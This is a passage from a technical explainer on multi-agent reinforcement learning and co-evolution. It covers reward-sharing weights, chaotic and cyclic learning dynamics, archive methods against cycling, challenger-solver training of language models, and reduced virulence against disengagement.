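Some systems use SVO without adding up weighted rewards. In *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), the angle is a target for how reward should be distributed, and the agent receives a penalty for missing it. A target of 45° means equal rewards, which two agents can achieve by both doing badly, while a weighted sum at 45° favors a high total. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) keeps the weights and adds a separate preference for fairness. Designers can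 also soften a contest without changing λ, for instance through reduced virulence, which gives less credit to a side that always wins.

With language models, a prompt can set the orientation without any training. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash play five settlers on Mars who must maintain shared equipment while collecting points for themselves. Players described as selfish spent 8.3 blocks of time on the equipment and scored 8.8 points, while those described as cooperative spent 40.8 blocks and scored 3.7 points. Prompts are a poor way to find the point at which behaviour changes, though, because a description like "selfish" has no exact λ.

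### How much sharing is enough?

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for that point directly. Each agent keeps a share $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. They define a game's self-interest level as the largest $s$ at which cooperating is still the better choice for everyone. Their earlier paper, *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), finds this level with algebra for games small enough to write out as a table. For the six-player pot above, the level is 0.25.

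For larger games, they trained seven agents, first to maximise their own rewards, which usually made them selfish, and then with $s$ falling in steps. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when more are left nearby, and never grow back in a patch that the agents have stripped bare. Clean Up is a version of the river-cleaning game described earlier. The table gives the group's total reward, with the spread over five training runs. The second column converts $s$ into the coupling weight towards each of the other six agents.

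| Share kept | λ | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | −0.20 | 208 ± 231 | – |
| 0.33 | −0.33 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 0.29 | −0.40 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 0.25 | −0.50 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 0.22 | −0.60 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |

In Commons Harvest, as in Pong, the change came as a jump. The reward nearly doubled when λ moved from −0.33 to −0.40, and further sharing added nothing. Before the jump, the spread in reward across groups was larger than the average reward at a share of 0.46 and still more than half of it at 0.33, probably because some groups had already learned restraint while others still stripped the patches. Clean Up improved more gradually. In one recorded run, an agent came to spend all its time cleaning and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of the others' rewards.

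The threshold also depends on where training starts. Agents that had learned the game alone, and so had no selfish habits towards others, learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more of their reward than the self-interest level allows, but they took longer. Willis and colleagues still recommend the stricter level because it was enough to get selfish groups to cooperate.

In the mushroom game, sharing made the total slightly worse. Eating a green mushroom makes more green mushrooms grow, so an agent that thinks far enough ahead already prefers them for selfish reasons. Sharing had no conflict to remove, and it probably made each agent's own best strategy harder to learn. The angle changed what Madhushani's agents ate in the same game, but a change in behaviour doesn't necessarily make the group better off.

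#### When the weight breaks the learner

Changing the weight can also change which algorithms work best. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) trained 16 algorithms on 20 games that mix cooperation and competition. They kept each game's rules fixed and made the reward private, partly shared or fully shared. In 11 games, the best-performing type of algorithm changed between private and partly shared reward. In most of those, agents that learned independently did best when reward was private, while algorithms that pool the agents' information during training did best once partners' payoffs counted.

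In one game with six agents, three related algorithms broke down numerically in all 39 runs with partly shared reward and all 39 with fully shared reward, but in only 4 of 39 with private reward. Pant and Yu can't tell whether the coupling itself was responsible, because adding other agents' payoffs also makes the reward larger and more variable, and either change could destabilize these algorithms. An experiment that varies λ should therefore keep the overall size of the reward constant, since otherwise it tests two changes at once.

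The published tests on language models are coarser. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained pairs of Qwen 2.5 7B agents on social dilemmas with either separate rewards (λ = 0) or summed rewards (λ = −1). The agents with summed rewards learned to cooperate, while those with separate rewards exploited partners that let them. Kumar's grid runs add lead and pure-adversary scoring. None of these experiments covers the values in between, where results in Pong and Commons Harvest changed most abruptly.

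### Random games

The experiments described so far each vary the weight in one or a few games. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) asked what happens in a typical game. They generated random payoffs for two players with 50 moves each, controlling only the correlation Γ between the two players' payoffs. The game is zero-sum at Γ = −1, the payoffs are unrelated at Γ = 0, and the players always receive identical payoffs at Γ = 1.

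Each player gives every move $i$ an attraction $Q_i$, updates it after each round and chooses the move with probability $x_i$:

$$Q_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i + \text{(average payoff of } i \text{ against the opponent's current mix)}, \qquad x_i = \frac{e^{\beta Q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta Q_k}}.$$

The parameter α controls how quickly a player forgets past rounds. At α = 0 it weighs all past rounds equally, and at α = 1 it remembers only the latest. The parameter β sets how strongly the player favours moves with high attraction. When players learn in small steps, only the ratio α/β matters.

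| Payoff correlation Γ | Fast forgetting (large α/β) | Long memory (small α/β) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | One fixed point | One of many fixed points |
| Near 0 | One fixed point | Often cycles |
| Moderately negative | One fixed point | Chaos |
| −1, two players | One fixed point | One fixed point, given any forgetting |

At a fixed point, the players stop changing their strategies. When there are many fixed points, the players' starting strategies determine which one they reach. In a cycle, they repeat the same sequence of strategies because each keeps adapting to the other's last change. In chaos, they never repeat, and tiny differences at the start grow until their behavior is impossible to predict. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, so a short run can make players that will settle look chaotic, or the reverse.

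The most complicated chaos appeared near Γ = −0.6 with long memory, and Galla and Farmer write that they don't understand why. The value is easier to place on the SVO scale. If the two players' original scores are independent and equally variable, and both players use the same angle, the correlation between their weighted rewards is

$$\Gamma = \sin 2\theta.$$

A correlation of −0.6 then corresponds to an angle of about −18°, or λ = 1/3. So in these games mild opposition makes learning less stable than lead scoring does. Pure-adversary scoring on both sides gives Γ = 0, because each player's reward depends only on the other's score, and the two scores are unrelated. As λ increases, the players' rewards therefore become more opposed until λ reaches 1, and less opposed after that.

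#### More than two players

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extended the analysis to $p$ players. When payoffs are uncorrelated, learning settles on a single fixed point only if α/β exceeds $\sqrt{e(p-1)}$. That threshold is 1.6 for two players, 3.7 for six and 4.9 for ten, so larger groups have to forget faster to settle. Below the threshold, the outcome still depends on Γ, with chaos typical when payoffs are negatively correlated and many fixed points typical when they are positively correlated.

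With three or more players, zero-sum games also lose their special stability, and chaos appears over a range of memory lengths even at Γ = −1. One likely reason is that no two players in such a game are complete opponents. With three players, the correlation between any two players' payoffs is only −0.5, and two of them can gain together at the third's expense.

These results rest mostly on a calculation for games with infinitely many moves. Payoff tables grow so quickly with the number of players that Sanders and colleagues could simulate two-player games with 50 moves per player, but five-player games with only four. In those small five-player games, learning was more stable than the calculation predicts.

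#### What the average leaves out

Learning can reach a fixed point where the agents play badly. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar learning rule to games with two players and two moves each. Players who forget quickly or respond weakly to payoffs end up choosing almost at random, which can be far from any sensible strategy.

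For players who respond strongly, the outcome depended on how each one's best move changes with the other's. If both do best by matching, there are several fixed points. If one wants to match and the other to differ, as in matching pennies, players who adapt quickly tend to cycle or fall into low-dimensional chaos. Matching pennies is zero-sum, so the stability that Galla and Farmer found at Γ = −1 also depends on players changing their strategies slowly.

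Γ alone does not determine whether play is chaotic. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, the two players' payoffs have a correlation of exactly −0.6, the value at which random games were most chaotic. But defecting is always the better move, so players who respond strongly to payoffs settle on defection.

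## Why do opposed populations go round in circles?

Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, matching pennies has no move that is always best. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would have won by switching, so one player always has a reason to change.

Let $x$ be how strongly the first player leans towards heads, from 1 (always heads) through 0 (an even chance) to −1 (always tails), and let $y$ be the same for the second player. The first player's average payoff is $xy$, which they try to maximise and the second player tries to minimise. The only equilibrium, meaning a point where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is $x = y = 0$.

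### Circling in the smallest game

Suppose both players continuously adjust their lean in the direction that raises their own payoff. Raising $x$ by one unit adds $y$ to the first player's payoff, and raising $y$ by one unit takes $x$ from the second player's, so

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -x.$$

If both players initially lean towards heads, the first is winning and leans further that way, while the second shifts towards tails. Once the second player favours tails, the first follows. The second then goes back to heads, and the first follows again. The squared distance from the equilibrium, $x^2+y^2$, changes at the rate $2xy - 2yx = 0$, so the players circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it.

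Computers update in steps rather than continuously. If both players move at once with step size η, their new squared distance is

$$(x+\eta y)^2 + (y-\eta x)^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Each step follows the circle's tangent and so ends slightly outside the circle. With η = 0.1, each step increases the squared distance from the centre by 1% and the distance by about 0.5%. One lap takes 63 steps and leaves the players 37% further out. Players who start at a distance of 0.1 reach a distance of 1 after about 460 steps, when a player may be showing the same side of the coin every time. With η = 0.01, the players still move outward, but only by 3% a lap.

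In the attacker-defender loop described at the start, the two sides take turns instead. In this game, taking turns keeps $x^2+y^2+\eta xy$ constant, so the players move around a nearly circular ellipse without spiraling outward or reaching the equilibrium.

A small penalty on each player's own lean changes that. Let the first player maximise $xy - \tfrac{c}{2}x^2$ and the second minimise $xy + \tfrac{c}{2}y^2$. The penalty shrinks both leans a little at every step, so each step multiplies the squared distance by $(1-\eta c)^2 + \eta^2$.

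| Updates with step size 0.1 | Distance from equilibrium, per step | After one lap |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | grows 0.5% | 37% further away |
| Taking turns | varies by about 5% within a lap | back where it was |
| Both at once, penalty $c$ = 0.1 | shrinks 0.5% | 27% closer |

At this step size, a penalty just above 0.05 is enough to make the players converge. Forgetting has a similar effect in Galla and Farmer's analysis, where it lets two-player zero-sum games settle. The penalty pulls towards 0, which happens to be the equilibrium here, so it doesn't change where the players settle. If the equilibrium were at $x = y = 0.5$, the same penalty would make them settle at about 0.45 and 0.54 instead.

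The coupling weight λ can determine whether players chase each other at all. Suppose the first player scores $4xy$ and the second $2xy$, so both score higher by matching. Their fitnesses, $S_{\text{own}} - \lambda \cdot S_{\text{opp}}$, are $(4-2\lambda)xy$ and $(2-4\lambda)xy$. When λ is below 0.5, both factors are positive, and the players settle on the same side of the coin. Between 0.5 and 2, only the second factor is negative, so the second player gains fitness by differing while the first still gains by matching, and they chase each other. Above 2, both gain fitness by differing, so they settle on opposite sides, where both score badly.

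### Rock-paper-scissors and the average

Evolving populations often jump between distinct strategies instead of changing gradually. Suppose Red and Blue take turns evolving a strategy for rock-paper-scissors, and Red starts with rock. Blue finds paper, Red finds scissors, Blue finds rock, Red finds paper, Blue finds scissors, and Red is back at rock. Each new strategy always beats the one it evolved against, but after six changes neither side is any better.

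The equilibrium is to play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. Selection never leads there, because paper does better than any mixture against an opponent that always plays rock. Averaged over the whole loop, though, each side plays the three moves equally often, which is exactly the equilibrium mixture.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved that this gap is normal in zero-sum games. The paper studied a large family of learning rules called "follow the regularised leader". Under these rules, a player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and plays the mixture of actions that maximises this total minus a fixed penalty for lopsided mixtures. The family includes replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which a strategy spreads in proportion to its advantage over the average.

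If the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The proof relies mainly on two facts, both illustrated by the circle in the $xy$ game. First, a set of nearby starting points keeps its volume as it moves, so it can't collapse onto the equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues measure this volume in terms of accumulated payoff differences, not the mixtures themselves. Second, one quantity stays constant throughout the run, as $x^2+y^2$ does in the $xy$ game, which keeps the run within a bounded region.

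The result still holds when the two players use different penalties, and when the designer multiplies one side's payoffs by a positive constant. If some actions belong to no equilibrium, the players abandon them and circle among the rest. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and each player uses just one action in it. The two-firm market under lead scoring has such an equilibrium, at 6 units each, so it settles even though the firms are completely opposed.

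A small penalty stopped the players in the $xy$ game from going round because it was applied again at every step. Regularised learners still go round forever because the penalty in "follow the regularised leader" is fixed while the running total keeps growing. After 1,000 rounds, the penalty counts for a thousandth as much per round.

These learners also do very well by the usual standard, regret, which is how much more a player would have earned, on average, by sticking to the best single action from the start. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that regret shrinks in proportion to 1 over the elapsed time, whatever the opponent does. Learners can cycle and still have low regret because an opponent that spends equal time on rock, paper and scissors leaves no single action that would have done better. The theorem covers learning in continuous time without noise. The outward spiral in the $xy$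 game suggests that the outcome can be worse when players take large simultaneous steps.

A designer who wants a strategy that is hard to exploit should therefore use the average over a run rather than the last version. With programs or neural networks, that means storing old versions and picking one at random each time, since averaging the code itself would produce nonsense.

### When a population keeps what it finds

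Some opposed games have an equilibrium that a population can find and hold. *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) describes earlier proofs that co-evolutionary algorithms can find the equilibrium efficiently in a range of games where each strategy is a string of bits and there are far too many strings to try them all. The paper studies what happens after a population finds the equilibrium, because the population can then lose it.

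Their guarantees apply to strict equilibria, where a player does strictly worse if it alone changes strategy. Whether a population keeps such an equilibrium depends mainly on mutation. Let $q$ be the probability that mutation leaves a selected pair, one from each population, unchanged. Keeping half of all pairs at the equilibrium requires $q$ to be at least about 0.5, even with perfect selection, because mutation can still change the copies.

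Real selection methods need more than this. One of them draws two pairs at random and keeps the first if each of its members does at least as well against the other as its rival from the second pair would. Otherwise it keeps the second pair. For this method, a share γ of pairs at a unique strict equilibrium is safe if

$$q > \frac{1}{(3\sqrt{\gamma} - 2\gamma)^2}.$$

"Safe" means that the share is overwhelmingly likely to stay above γ for a time that grows exponentially with population size. At γ = 9/16, the formula requires more than 79% of pairs to go unmutated. At γ = 1/4, it would require more than 100%, which is impossible, so the guarantee doesn't cover a population in which only a few members have found the equilibrium. Lowering the mutation rate makes the equilibrium easier to keep but also makes it harder to find in the first place. Benford and Lehre prove that for some games the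 threshold can't be improved.

Experiments tested the theory on three zero-sum games with 10,000 strategies on each side, with 25 runs per setting. The observed boundary between keeping and losing the equilibrium fell between the theoretical limits. However, each run allowed only 400,000 payoff evaluations, and this selection method needs about 30,000 per generation, so the populations had only about 13 generations in which to lose the equilibrium.

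None of this helps with rock-paper-scissors or matching pennies. Against an opponent that plays each move equally often, every strategy earns the same on average. The equilibrium therefore isn't strict, and a player can drift away from it without losing anything.

### Robots that chase and flee

In 1998 Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved controllers for small wheeled robots acting as predator and prey. The predator scored 1 if it touched the prey and 0 otherwise, and the prey scored the reverse. According to Casas's summary, they concluded that competition didn't guarantee continuous improvement, because the populations could cycle between strategies that worked only for a time.

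Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, explain the cycle with four movement strategies. Predators use A, which beats the prey's strategy B. The prey discover C, a small genetic change from B, which beats A. The predators then discover D, close to A, which beats C. But B beats D, so the prey return to B and the predators return to A. This is the matching pennies cycle again. Populations enter it easily because each step takes only a small mutation.

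A much longer follow-up experiment in simulation evolved 80 predators and 80 prey for 150,000 generations, and was repeated five times for each method. It measured progress by testing robots from every 10,000th generation against opponents from earlier and later ones. With ordinary co-evolution, where all 80 robots on one side met all 80 on the other, robots did no better against opponents from much earlier generations than against current ones, so there was no sign of lasting improvement.

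Their remedy was to discard robots that had improved only against the opponents they trained with. Ten robots evolved against ten opponents for 100 generations. The ten new versions then competed with the 80 originals for 80 places, based on their results against all 80 opponents. The 70 opponents not used in training worked like held-out data, which machine-learning researchers use to detect when a model has memorised its training examples.

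With this filter, predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against prey of their own time and 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The corresponding scores for prey against predators were 0.75 and 0.9. Both predators and prey also did better against opponents evolved by ordinary co-evolution than against opponents evolved with the filter. With only five runs per method, a failure to find progress could mean that it was too small to detect, but the contests between robots from different methods make that less likely to be the full explanation.

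The filter that produced this result changed how many different opponents a new behaviour had to do well against before the population adopted it. Predators and prey remained fully opposed, with a predator gaining exactly what its prey lost.

### Attackers and defenders on a network

Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, looked for similar dynamics in a simulated computer network. A red team of six agents tries to disrupt the network, and a blue team of five defends it. Whenever ordinary users can't do their work, Blue loses points and Red gains them. Hemberg and colleagues evolved the teams' controllers with four methods. Two adjusted tables of action probabilities, and the others evolved short pieces of code. With each method, they first evolved one side against a fixed, hand-written opponent and then evolved both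 sides together.

Each population had only 10 members, and each member met all 10 opponents. The runs lasted at least 20 generations, with six trials per setting. Teams that evolved together reached lower peak scores than teams facing a fixed opponent, and their scores fluctuated more. The algorithm kept the best member of each generation, but the opponents changed, so a team could lose a good score without changing itself. Hemberg and colleagues report "indications of oscillation" for one of the two versions that evolved code.

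Fluctuating scores are weak evidence of cycling. They can also result from changing opponents, drift in small populations or randomness in the simulation, and nobody checked whether old strategies came back. The graphs don't show the variation between trials.

The lower peaks also don't show that co-evolution made both teams worse. Red gains what Blue loses, so they can't both do badly in the same contests. Both peaks can fall only because each comparison uses a different opponent. The fixed red opponent was so weak that some randomly generated blue teams already had a perfect score of 0 against it. To find out which method trains better defenders, Hemberg and colleagues would need to test both kinds of blue team against attackers that neither has met, which they list as future work.

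### Making candidates face the past

Simione and Nolfi's filter uses only current opponents. An older remedy is to store the best candidate from each generation in an archive, sometimes called a hall of fame, and test new candidates against the stored ones. A strategy that beats only the latest opponent then gains little. In the robots' loop, prey that return to B still have to face predators using A.

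In rock-paper-scissors, if an archive of past opponents has equal amounts of rock, paper and scissors, all three score the same against it. The archive then removes the reward for switching, but the game still has no best strategy. An archive can produce better candidates only if the game has strategies that do well against many opponents.

Core War seems to be such a game. In *Digital Red Queen*, programs share a memory of 8,000 cells and compete to make each other crash. At every time step the surviving programs split a fixed amount of fitness, so a program gains both by staying alive and by eliminating others. The language model GPT-4.1 mini proposes changes to the programs. *Digital Red Queen* ran this process from 96 human-written programs and varied how many previous champions each new program had to face.

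Three champions form a cycle when the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, as in rock-paper-scissors. When new programs faced the last ten champions instead of only the last one, the number of cycles fell by 77%. The champions also became more general over the rounds, as measured by the average share of 317 unfamiliar human-written programs that each champion defeated or tied with.

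It rose even when each program faced only the latest champion, the setting with the most cycles. So lasting progress is compatible with rock-paper-scissors relations among champions. When three champions beat each other in a circle, no ranking can put all the champions in order, but a run can contain many such triplets without ever returning to an old strategy. The short-history runs also retained old strategies, because every search started with all the earlier champions among its candidates. If an old champion already beat the latest one, the search could pick it again.

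The programs in the archive never change, so this is an easier setting than two populations that both adapt. The archive also slows the race down. In the eleventh round of a run that keeps every opponent, the newest champion is one of eleven, and each later champion has less influence. Behaviour changed less from round to round partly because the set of opponents was changing less.

The robot studies found other drawbacks to using an archive. According to Simione and Nolfi, the robots that evolved against the whole archive in 1998 kept improving against their ancestors but ended up less effective than robots that had evolved without one. Facing more and more old opponents can make a population settle too early on a mediocre strategy or overfit to the few kinds of opponent that its own run happened to produce. Casas describes a related problem in which beating ancestors gradually matters more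 than beating the current generation.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compares four remedies on predators and prey, giving each 75 billion simulated steps. The first is the plain archive, from which each robot meets ten random opponents. Each test therefore takes the same amount of computation, but after 1,000 generations any given opponent, including the newest, has about a 1% chance of being in the sample. The second removes weak and redundant opponents from the archive. It worked best with room for up to 25,000 opponents, and choosing which to remove requires storing results between many pairs of generations. The third has ten separate populations fill one archive to make it more varied. The fourth is a version of Simione and Nolfi's filter and uses no archive.

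All four methods led to lasting progress in the long run, and the filter did best. The study's abstract describes the filter as the only method that produced global progress "during evolution", which contradicts the first finding unless it means progress without setbacks. Either way, storing ancestors is evidently not the only way to prevent cycling.

#### A fixed reference opponent

Keeping one reference opponent instead of thousands takes fewer resources. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025), a candidate's fitness combines its result against a stored "marker" with its average result against a sample of current opponents. The marker stays the same until a candidate does well enough on both measures to replace it. This makes scores from different generations partly comparable, which they are not when every opponent changes.

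Shi and colleagues tested this on rock-paper-scissors and on versions with 100 and 1,000 strategies, and measured how far play was from equilibrium at the start and end. With the marker and its related controls, the distance fell by 99% with three strategies, 62% with 100 and 4% with 1,000. In all three games, the same evolutionary method without them ended further from equilibrium than it started.

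The marker helped less as the number of strategies grew, probably because one opponent represents a smaller part of a larger game. In the largest version, a method that stores many strategies and calculates the best mixture of them finished about ten times closer to the equilibrium than the marker method. Designers also have to tune the threshold that controls when the marker changes. A good threshold depends on the size of the payoffs and on the game's equilibria, which designers usually don't know in advance, so Shi and colleagues built a second controller to adjust it during the run. The threshold settled near 0 in rock-paper-scissors and at 3.39 and 1.10 in two coordination games.

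### A task-writer chasing a moving target

Training can also go in circles when the two sides aren't fully opposed. In several recent systems for language models, a challenger writes questions and a solver learns to answer them. The challenger gets the highest reward for questions that the solver answers correctly about half the time, since the solver learns little from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. As the solver improves, different questions earn the highest reward.

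Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, prove that this can make the challenger's latest update counterproductive. In their model a solver has ability φ, a question has difficulty τ, and the chance of a correct answer is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\varphi-\tau)}}.$$

The solver's success rate is 50% when φ = τ, and the challenger's objective is to bring it as close to 50% as possible. Suppose all the challenger's questions are slightly too hard. The challenger makes them slightly easier, but meanwhile the solver improves so much that even the old questions would now be too easy.

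| | Ability | Difficulty | Success rate | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.30 | 42.6% | 7.4 points |
| Challenger makes questions easier | 0 | 0.25 | 43.8% | 6.2 points |
| Solver improves | 0.5 | 0.25 | 56.2% | 6.2 points |
| Solver improves, challenger had not moved | 0.5 | 0.30 | 55.0% | 5.0 points |

The challenger made its questions easier, which was right for the old solver but wrong for the improved one. This happens exactly when the questions' difficulty lies between the solver's old and new ability. If the questions are still too hard for the improved solver, making them easier was correct.

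The theorem concerns one small update, so it doesn't show that training keeps going back and forth. In the model, the challenger would usually reverse direction only once if the solver improved steadily. After the last step in the example, the questions are too easy, so the challenger makes them harder, and this remains the right direction as long as their difficulty is behind the solver's ability. The direction reverses again only if the challenger overshoots that ability or the solver gets worse. Both are plausible in practice, because a challenger makes many updates before the solver changes, and a solver that trains on wrong answers can deteriorate.

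To look for instability in a real system, Fan and colleagues reproduced R-Zero, a 2025 method that uses no human data. R-Zero trains a challenger against a frozen solver, trains a new solver on that challenger's questions, and repeats. They then tested the solvers from every round on every challenger's questions, with another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplying the correct answers. In a stable process, each solver should do worse on later challengers' questions, and later solvers should do better on any given set.

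Neither pattern held consistently. The third challenger's questions were harder than the earlier ones, the fourth's were easier for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again. When Fan and colleagues matched solvers with challengers from the same stage, accuracy averaged about 44.3%, below the 50% target, and showed no trend toward it.

The easier fourth set is the most interesting of these results, because the challenger moved in the wrong direction for the whole series of solvers. But one dip in a handful of rounds could have other causes, such as chance differences between training runs. The low average is even weaker evidence. R-Zero has no outside answers, so its challenger is trained to write questions on which half of the solver's attempts agree with the solver's most common answer. When that answer is wrong, true accuracy can be below 50% even if the challenger has hit its target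 exactly.

To keep the target from moving, they first train the challenger against a solver that never changes, asking it for questions that this solver gets right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. Then they freeze the challenger, have it write up to 60,000 questions based on documents, and train the solver on them from easy to hard. The answers come from a majority vote over eight attempts by a copy of the solver that reads the source document, while the version in training sees only the question.

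The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. SPICE is another method that bases its questions on documents, but its challenger and solver still train together.

| Starting model | Untrained | R-Zero | SPICE | DARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9 | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 24.6 | 35.2 | 38.4 | 40.6 |

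DARC beats R-Zero by 2.6 to 5.4 points, but it also has documents and better answers to learn from. SPICE is the fairer comparison because Fan and colleagues ran it themselves with the same documents. DARC beats it by 2.0 to 2.4 points, though that lead still includes the effect of the better answers. When they replaced the trained challenger with a general-purpose model, the 4B model lost only 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.4 in general reasoning. They didn't test a version of DARC that differed only in training the two roles together, so it is unclear how much the fixed target contributed.

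Fixing the target also removes the main attraction of co-evolution, a test that gets harder as the solver improves. DARC's hardest questions are those that the original, untrained solver answers correctly a fifth of the time. Once these become too easy, the solver needs a new challenger. If the designers train one against the improved solver, the target moves again, but only once per round of training and at a time they choose.

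## Why does full opposition sometimes stop learning?

When strategies go round in circles, some candidates still score better than others, so selection can favor them even if this produces no overall improvement. In disengagement, one side wins every contest, so the results give selection no basis for choosing among the candidates on either side. In this invented example, three Blue programs each play three Red ones, and the first to reach 10 points wins.

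| | Against Red 1 | Against Red 2 | Against Red 3 | Blue's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue A | 9–10 | 8–10 | 9–10 | 0 |
| Blue B | 3–10 | 4–10 | 2–10 | 0 |
| Blue C | 0–10 | 1–10 | 0–10 | 0 |

Blue A came close to winning each of its three contests, while Blue C hardly scored. But if fitness is the number of contests won, every Blue has a fitness of 0 and every Red has 3, so selection chooses parents at random on both sides. Mutation continues, and most random changes to a working program make it worse, so both sides tend to deteriorate.

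Full opposition helps cause this. A fourth Red that beats B and C but loses to A would be the only Red whose results separate A from the other two, so it would be Blue's most useful opponent. It would also have the lowest fitness of the four Reds, so selection would remove it. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) explains that a side close to winning everything keeps eliminating the members its opponents could have learned from. The danger is greater when one side has an easier job. For example, it is much easier to find a list that a poor sorting network fails to sort than to find a network that sorts every list.

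### Rewarding attackers for winning most contests

Cartlidge and Seth Bullock, his supervisor, developed a remedy called reduced virulence. The name comes from parasites, which can spread less if they kill their hosts too quickly. The myxoma virus, released in Australia in 1950 to control rabbits, at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Milder strains later spread better because their hosts lived long enough to pass them on.

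In the artificial version, an attacker gets the highest fitness for winning most of its contests. Let $x$ be its number of wins divided by the number that the best current attacker won, and let $v$ be the virulence, which the designer sets between 0.5 and 1. The attacker's fitness is

$$f = \frac{2x}{v} - \frac{x^2}{v^2},$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $x = v$. Suppose each attacker plays five contests and the best one wins all five. With $v = 0.75$, an attacker that wins four has $x = 0.8$ and a fitness of $2.133 - 1.138 = 0.996$. The best attacker gets only 0.889.

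| Contests won | $v$ = 1 | $v$ = 0.75 | $v$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **1.00** | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.96 | **1.00** | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.96 | **0.96** |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.78 | **0.96** |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At $v = 1$, more wins are always better, as in ordinary co-evolution. At lower values, the attacker is an opponent only up to a certain number of wins, beyond which it gains fitness by losing more often.

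Cartlidge first tested the method on a game with an obvious solution. Each player is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the string with more ones wins. He gave attackers an advantage by making 75% of their mutations produce a one, compared with 50% for defenders. In a typical run with $v = 1$, both sides got close to 100 ones and then disengaged. Without selection, the attackers drifted back towards 75 ones and the defenders towards 50. With $v = 0.75$ from the start, the two sides stayed engaged throughout. When 90% of the attackers' mutations produced ones, ordinary attackers permanently outperformed the defenders within 50 generations, but reduced virulence still prevented disengagement.

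Changing $v$ didn't reverse disengagement once it had happened. Cartlidge started some runs with the attackers already winning everything, and the time until a defender first avoided defeat was the same at all three values of $v$. This is because attackers that win every contest all have $x = 1$ in the formula, and therefore the same fitness, whatever $v$ is.

The method also makes attackers less demanding. To measure this, Cartlidge let a single population play against itself, so that neither side could pull ahead. After 600 generations, the average string had 99.1 ones with virulence $v = 1$, 94.8 with $v = 0.75$ and 75.1 with $v = 0.5$. A designer should therefore keep virulence as high as possible without losing engagement, but the right value is hard to know in advance.

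In a more realistic test, Cartlidge evolved sorting networks of 45 comparisons to sort 13 numbers, against opponents that each held 40 lists, and repeated each setting 30 times. Both lower values of $v$ produced significantly better networks than $v = 1$, especially in small populations. When any network could meet any opponent, ordinary co-evolution did not significantly beat random test lists until each side had 100 members. In smaller populations, disengagement had apparently cancelled out the benefit of opponents that adapt.

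One weakness is that the formula restrains attackers even when they are losing. If the best attacker wins only two contests out of five, it still has $x = 1$. With $v = 0.75$, its fitness is 0.89, the same as an attacker that wins only one. Cartlidge therefore tried raising $v$ when scores within a population were spread out and lowering it when they bunched together. In the self-playing version of the numbers game, this brought the average back to about 99 ones. On sorting networks, it did no better than a fixed, lower virulence.

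### Comparing members of the same side

Another solution keeps the two sides fully opposed but changes how a contest affects selection. Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, remove any individual after a set number of defeats. In their first version, a Blue was defeated when it lost to a Red, and the populations disengaged severely. In the revised version, two Blues play the same Red, and the lower scorer counts as defeated by the other.

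In the example at the start, Blue A now ranks above Blue B because it scored 9 points against Red 1 and Blue B scored 3. Selection can favour Blue A even though Red 1 won both contests. The Reds can be compared too, since Red 2 held Blue A to 8 points and Red 1 allowed it 9.

Each comparison uses the results of two contests, but only one has to be new, because Miconi and Channon use most results twice. After Blue B has played Red 1, Red 2 also plays Blue B, and the two scores determine which Red wins the comparison.

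Karl Sims's virtual creatures already competed in much this way, since all members of a species faced the same opponent and received continuous scores. Miconi and Channon think this is why Sims's method didn't disengage. They ran each method 12 times on his task, in which creatures compete for a cube, with 150,000 contests per run. With lenient selection, their algorithm won by a wide margin. They then made their copy of Sims's method more selective, as the original had been, and it produced good creatures faster. Their own algorithm caught up only near the end, even with stricter selection. Neither method disengaged, so these results concern speed and stability. The evidence that comparing members of the same side prevents disengagement comes from their abandoned first version.

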